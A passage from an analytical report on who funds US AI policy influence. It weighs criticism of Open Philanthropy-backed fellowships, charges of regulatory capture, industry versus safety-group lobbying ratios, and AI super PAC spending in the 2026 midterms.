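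These are good answers to the suggestion that Open Philanthropy gives fellows instructions, but weaker answers to the charge of dependence. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Horizon has other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, but its later funding is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage giving accounts for other people, and the list does not name the original donors. RAND's donor list attributes one gift from the National Philanthropic Trust to a recommendation by Coefficient Giving, so some of Horizon's money may have come the same way.

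Some people sympathetic to effective altruism accepted part of this criticism. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a discussion on the movement's online forum, one commenter called the point about investments, board seats and marriage "a very reasonable thing to say". The commenter also guessed, with about 70 percent confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with other partnerships between companies and foundations. Bordelon's own reporting gives that guess some support, since he wrote on 3 December 2023 that Google, Microsoft and other tech giants were also funding key congressional staff in the AI debate.

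### Diversion from present harms

Bordelon reported that critics feared the network would draw Congress away from "more immediate rules" for tech firms, which might address discrimination by automated systems or job losses. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former White House adviser, told Bordelon that there was a push to make long-term risk "the only thing we should care about".

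In its 2021 advertisement, Open Philanthropy sought people with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI, biosecurity and related technologies. This was not an ideological test, since someone can study those effects and still oppose regulation, but it probably produced a group more worried about catastrophe than AI specialists in general are.

Zwetsloot replied that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and gave auditing AI tools for equity as an example. Another fellow helped run a federal programme that distributed free COVID tests and masks. The safety groups have also lobbied on present harms, including deepfakes and companion chatbots. Congress has since passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which addresses a present harm, but has not passed a licensing law for advanced AI.

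None of this rules out diversion. Congress might have done more about discrimination without the network, and a few examples of fellows' work can't show how they spent most of their time. The placements alone can't confirm what critics feared would happen. A proper test would compare the bills and hearings of offices that had fellows with those of similar offices that did not, before and after the fellows arrived.

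Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Bordelon had treated the two sides unequally. They objected that he let Venkatasubramanian ask what the predictions of catastrophe were based on, although effective altruists had written about this at great length. Another commenter answered that most of this writing was for insiders and that the movement had done too little to explain itself to others.

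### Rules that protect large firms

The third accusation is regulatory capture, meaning that a regulated industry, or part of it, bends the rules to its own advantage. A licence requires tests, paperwork and lawyers. A company with billions of dollars can absorb these costs and insure itself against liability more easily than a start-up can. On this view, rules that appear to burden OpenAI and Anthropic would keep out their competitors.

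Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, told Bordelon the opposite. Rules for the most advanced models would create costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources", he wrote, and would give an advantage to start-ups with less dangerous systems, which the rules would not cover. But Venkatasubramanian said limits on who may work on "risky" AI would favour today's leading companies. He summarised the network's message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you."

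Levine and Venkatasubramanian may have different small companies in mind. As Levine says, a rule written for the most advanced developers would not apply to a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model, but one that wants to train a rival to OpenAI's model would have to follow the same rule as OpenAI with much less money. The effect on small companies therefore depends on where the law sets the threshold and whether legislators move it as ordinary systems become more powerful. A liability law with no exemption would also apply to small developers that a licensing law would not cover.

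Whether the safety groups want this protection for large firms is a separate question. *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, a post on the Technoskeptic newsletter, attacks Politico's February 2024 article for the "convoluted logic" of treating calls for regulation as a way to avoid it. The post goes too far, since companies do sometimes support regulation that hurts their rivals more. But the capture theory does not easily explain why the Center for AI Policy ran out of money in 2025, since the richest AI companies could have funded the group if it were a useful front for them.

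### The charge in other hands

In July 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the argument and asked four federal agencies whether outside organisations were paying staff who carried out Biden's executive order. In his letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he cited Bordelon's October article for the "reasonable concerns" of critics. He also pointed out that agencies need not report these staff loans to the government's central personnel office, so outsiders cannot easily count them.

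Some of Bordelon's distinctions are missing from Cruz's later statements. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, treats Moskovitz's fellows as an example of influence by "large AI technology companies". In the September letter to RAND, Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. He also described Matheny as a current Anthropic trustee, although Matheny's term had been due to end the previous December.

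Cruz also widened his targets. As committee chairman, he investigated the Future of Privacy Forum and accused it of promoting an AI "safety" agenda, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. His examples included the group's support for state laws against AI bias and discrimination. Bordelon's critics feared Congress would neglect these present harms, so Cruz was using the suspicion of "safety" against work they wanted more of.

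On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, extended the criticism to the "EA" and AI safety lobby, which he said had allied itself with the left and was angry about losing influence (Fortune 2025).

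Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He also said working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and the need for a federal standard, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought it "convenient" for people who want faster development to dismiss safety as a commercial tactic. Sacks had a stronger case than Bordelon's critics in one respect, because Anthropic sells AI and has an obvious stake in the rules, but he would still need evidence that Anthropic chose its positions to hurt rivals. By August 2026 he had left office but was repeating the accusation on a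 podcast, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

New documents revived the conflict-of-interest charge in April 2026. Matheny had used the personnel act to bring Ben Buchanan into the Biden White House from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) links this to the chip export limits that Buchanan helped design and Anthropic later defended. But the same documents show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month for Buchanan's salary while he worked at the White House. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

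In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his personal stake in Anthropic, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from it himself, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

Critics have since cited much larger sums. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, reported that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. The New York Post used the figures in an article about AI "doomers", and Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes part of that article. Most of the $5.9 billion went to other causes, such as global health, unless Open Philanthropy's AI grants have become far larger since October 2023 or the network's other donors gave billions for AI.

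## The case that industry far outspends the safety groups

Companies employ most of the lobbyists, although a handful of donors paid for most of the fellowships and grants that worry critics of the safety groups. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, complained in October 2026 that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The remark appears in the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a review of new lobbying reports.

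The argument holds without the word "all". A company that sells AI can pay lobbyists out of its revenue every year, while a nonprofit has to persuade its donors to give again. The company can also hire enough lobbyists to follow every bill that might affect it. A fellow may help an office draft a bill, but the bill still has to get through committees, amendments and a vote in each chamber, and companies can afford to have someone working on it at every stage.

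### How much industry spends

Public Citizen found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI issues at least once in 2025. That was 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. Many worked for several clients, and counting each lobbyist once per client brings the total to 6,110. Companies and their trade associations accounted for 82 percent of that total. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 AI lobbyists, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55. The AI Policy Network, which has one of the larger teams among the safety groups, listed seven in mid-2026.

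The other 18 percent includes unions, universities and advocacy groups of every kind, so the safety groups' own share is much smaller. But a lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year counts the same as one who worked only on AI. Software companies hired less than a third of the corporate AI lobbyists. Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association each had about 30, and most of them probably never discussed the risks of advanced AI with anyone in Congress. Public Citizen also claims that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but a count of lobbyists can't establish that.

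OpenSecrets counted 774 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2025. Public Citizen's wider search found more than 1,000.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the broadest spending estimate: lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. Bloomberg Government added up the income on every outside firm's report that contained one of its keywords, which range from "artificial intelligence" to "robotics" and "big data".

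This method overcounts some spending and misses other spending. If a firm lobbied for a client on AI, taxes and trade, the whole fee counts as AI-related. But the total excludes what organisations reported spending on their own lobbying, a large omission for companies with big Washington offices. It also excludes advice that doesn't appear in the filings. The defence company TurbineOne, for example, works on its AI messaging with a lobbying firm that isn't registered to lobby for it.

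The $130 million also includes spending by groups that do not want weaker rules. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million, about as much as the chipmaker Nvidia did. The songwriters' society ASCAP paid more than Anthropic did.

More recent figures cover individual companies' total lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech firm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 61 percent from a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's calculations.

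### Three ratios

Any ratio for 2025 relies on an estimate, because the safety groups' record is incomplete. Halving the two-year range for Americans for Responsible Innovation gives $0.9 million to $1.4 million. The Center for AI Policy adds about $150,000. If the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent as much as in 2024, and the American Security Fund paid its third-quarter fee in every quarter, those two add $390,000. The total is about $1.4 million to $1.9 million. The AI Policy Network and several smaller groups have no confirmed amounts, so $2 million is a reasonable working figure, though the true total could be $3 million.

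| Industry measure | Yearly amount | Ratio to $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related fees paid to outside firms, 2025 | Almost $130 million | About 65 to 1 |
| All lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, 2025 | $9 million to $18 million (estimate) | About 5 to 1 up to 9 to 1 |
| All lobbying by Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft | $40 million to $94 million (estimate, other years) | About 20 to 1 up to 47 to 1 |

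The first amount comes from Bloomberg Government. The second is based on the Project On Government Oversight's finding that the three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. That leaves about $18 million for 2024 and 2025 together, and more than half of that was probably spent in 2025 because their spending was rising.

The third range is the roughest. Its lower end comes from 2023, when each of the four companies spent more than $10 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta spent the most, at $5.9 million, so the four together spent at most $23.6 million that quarter, or about $94 million at a yearly rate.

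The ratios differ because they measure different things. The first compares the safety groups with every client that hired a lobbying firm and mentioned AI, including hospitals, retailers and record labels. It also compares the groups' total lobbying spending with only the outside fees the other clients paid. If only outside fees are counted for both, the safety groups spent perhaps $800,000 and the ratio rises above 150 to 1, but most of the other clients' spending still has little to do with the rules the safety groups want.

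The four technology companies' total lobbying budgets overstate their AI lobbying because the companies also lobby on antitrust, privacy, taxes, child safety and government contracts. They would keep large Washington offices even if AI were not an issue in Congress.

The three AI companies are a closer match, since nearly everything they sell depends on AI. But this group leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, which also build advanced models, and includes Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. If the four large companies spent a quarter of their lobbying budgets on AI, which is a guess, the whole group's AI lobbying would be roughly 10 to 20 times the safety groups' total. Industry has a large advantage on any of these measures, but the ratio of 65 to 1 exaggerates its advantage in lobbying on advanced AI.

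### Whether donors underfund advocacy

Shortly before the Center for AI Policy closed in 2025, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for money on the Effective Altruism Forum. The center's usual donors had declined to keep funding it, and it would have to shut within 30 days. Green-Lowe also argued that people who worry about AI safety should spend more on advocacy and less on research.

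The reasoning starts with Congress because it rarely repeals its own laws, while a new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to Biden's order on AI. Congress can also override the wishes of companies worth billions. But research won't lead to such a law unless someone explains it to the people who write bills. Green-Lowe was startled by how many congressional staff had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe.

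The center held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years, with an average of about six full-time staff. Three offices accepted its edits to AI bills, but none of those bills passed. It also wrote a model law that would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block the release of any system whose audit was inadequate.

Green-Lowe's best example is the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a minor bill that would have provided $5 million to develop identity checks for customers who order synthetic DNA. The checks were meant to stop a terrorist from using AI to design a biological weapon and then ordering the parts by post. The center was the only organisation listed as endorsing the bill. Green-Lowe argues that when no one else supports such a bill, Congress concludes that experts don't consider the risk important. If the network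 of donors, fellows and think tanks were as dominant as its critics believe, a cheap and fairly uncontroversial bill on one of its main concerns should have attracted more than one supporter.

This was a fundraising appeal, so Green-Lowe had reason to present the center's work favourably. Meetings show access but not influence, and Green-Lowe did not name the offices that accepted the edits. Donors were also funding advocacy elsewhere. If the Open Philanthropy Action Fund did give Americans for Responsible Innovation the reported $16.8 million, donors may have doubted the center rather than advocacy in general.

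Green-Lowe also reports that the center submitted 15 proposals to add AI safety measures to defence and general funding bills. Longterm Wiki credits the Center for AI Safety Action Fund with 15 very similar proposals, so it may have confused the two groups.

Green-Lowe's contrast between 299 corporate lobbyists and a few safety advocates drew an objection in the forum discussion that followed. In 2024, some lobbyists at a single firm represented OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund at the same time. Outside lobbyists have many clients and seldom work on only one cause, and some firms register everyone who helps on an account, whether or not the law requires it. The number of company staff who work specifically on advanced AI may therefore be much closer to the number of safety advocates.

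Green-Lowe accepted that the number of lobbyists is a poor measure of influence, but said it still shows how many people could notice a bill moving forward. With 299 lobbyists watching, Green-Lowe argued, the chance that all of them would miss a bill was close to zero. The objection weakens the picture of two opposing camps, but a lobbyist with two clients still does what each client pays for, and a company can usually buy more of that lobbyist's time.

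### Where Anthropic belongs

Anthropic develops some of the most advanced AI models and also supports some regulation of them. The Project On Government Oversight counts Anthropic's lobbying with OpenAI's and Nvidia's, while noting that companies' positions on regulation vary. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic as part of "Big AI" because the company stands to profit from AI and so has an interest in how the government regulates it. Grouping by financial interest is sensible for a study of money in politics, but it combines companies and investors that are paying for opposite results.

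Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks the technology industry's political spending, thinks the conflict "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). If White is right, some of the money spent in support of regulation also supports a company's position in the market. That would make the dispute harder to describe as industry against the public, though it wouldn't make the regulation bad.

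Whether Anthropic's lobbying counts as industry or safety spending can change the result more than any error in the filings. If Anthropic accounted for a third of the three companies' lobbying in 2025 and its share moved to the safety side, the ratio of 5 or 9 to 1 would fall below 2 to 1. But Anthropic lobbies for its own interests, and the filings don't show which side it took on each bill, so it makes more sense to count its own lobbying as industry spending. Its gifts to groups that campaign for regulation should be counted as support for the safety side from a donor with a stake in the outcome.

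### Election money

The gifts matter because the side that wanted more regulation was no longer the smaller spender in the 2026 midterm elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Safety and populist groups accounted for $44.4 million and the industry side for $27.9 million. The $44.4 million is more than 20 times the safety groups' estimated lobbying spending for 2025.

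The main network on the industry side is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors.

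Its main rival is built around Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation founded with Chris Stewart, a lobbyist for the AI Policy Network. Public First Action is tied to separate super PACs for Republicans and Democrats. The three nonprofits are legally separate, and Public First Action's spending does not appear in the other two groups' lobbying reports, so a total for Americans for Responsible Innovation alone greatly understates the money available to causes Carson helps lead.

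Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Journalists treated this as election money, for example in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). When Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million in July, it said that both gifts were for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election. The restriction is meaningful, but a group that can fund its policy work with one donor's money can spend more of its other money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to the network's super PAC, with no such limit.

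Most of Public First Action's early money came from donors other than Anthropic. Axios reported that the group had raised more than $80 million when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million. The nonprofit does not have to name the donors who gave the remaining $60 million or more.

The $44.4 million also includes groups that do not fit the usual description of AI safety. Guardrails Alliance gets money from tech workers and teachers' unions, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign leads Tomorrow Together. Gage calls them "AI populists" because they object mainly to who controls AI rather than to the technology. Transformer, the news outlet whose tracker Gage used, labels them "pro-safety" along with Public First.

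Which side spent more also depends on how Anthropic is classified. The largest contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. If Public First counts as an industry network because of its ties to Anthropic, reclassifying its spending in this race alone puts industry ahead, by about $43 million to $29 million.

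Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered, and all 10 candidates the populist groups opposed lost. But most of those 10 were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so their defeats are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Leading the Future's spending may also have had effects that election results don't show. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi 2026) quotes a donor who began giving because he feared that politicians would keep quiet about AI if a rich group threatened to go after them.

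### What the election count leaves out

Gage's $72.3 million covers independent expenditures, which is money spent for or against federal candidates without coordinating with a campaign. White's tracker counts $79 million in spending by the super PACs across 68 seats. The two totals may include different committees, but figures can differ even for a single race. Federal records show that Leading the Future's network spent $3.2 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, while press reports give $4.8 million.

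Neither count includes spending on state elections. Chenoweth reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) that super PACs on both sides of the debate have put money into these races. Michigan Public reported that Meta was also funding super PACs aimed at AI policy in Texas and California. States have passed most of the AI laws that companies dislike, so spending may matter most there, and including it could change the balance between the two sides.

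The count also excludes direct gifts to candidates and to political groups that are not mainly about AI. The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. That money could buy goodwill from an administration that has tried to block state AI laws, but the Brockmans may have had other reasons for giving.

Money raised is another measure. Campaign Legal Center calculated in September that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits connected with the industry, including those Anthropic supports. Leading the Future and its affiliates announced in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Yet the network finished the elections with just over $20 million, and Gage counted only $27.9 million in spending for the whole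 industry side.

Some of the missing money may have been promised but never paid. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. The rest may have gone to state races, staff, or advertising by affiliated nonprofits that did not ask people to vote for or against anyone. The super PACs' next reports to the Federal Election Commission, due on 3 December, should identify late donors and show more of the committees' running costs, but they won't reveal who gave to the nonprofits on either side.
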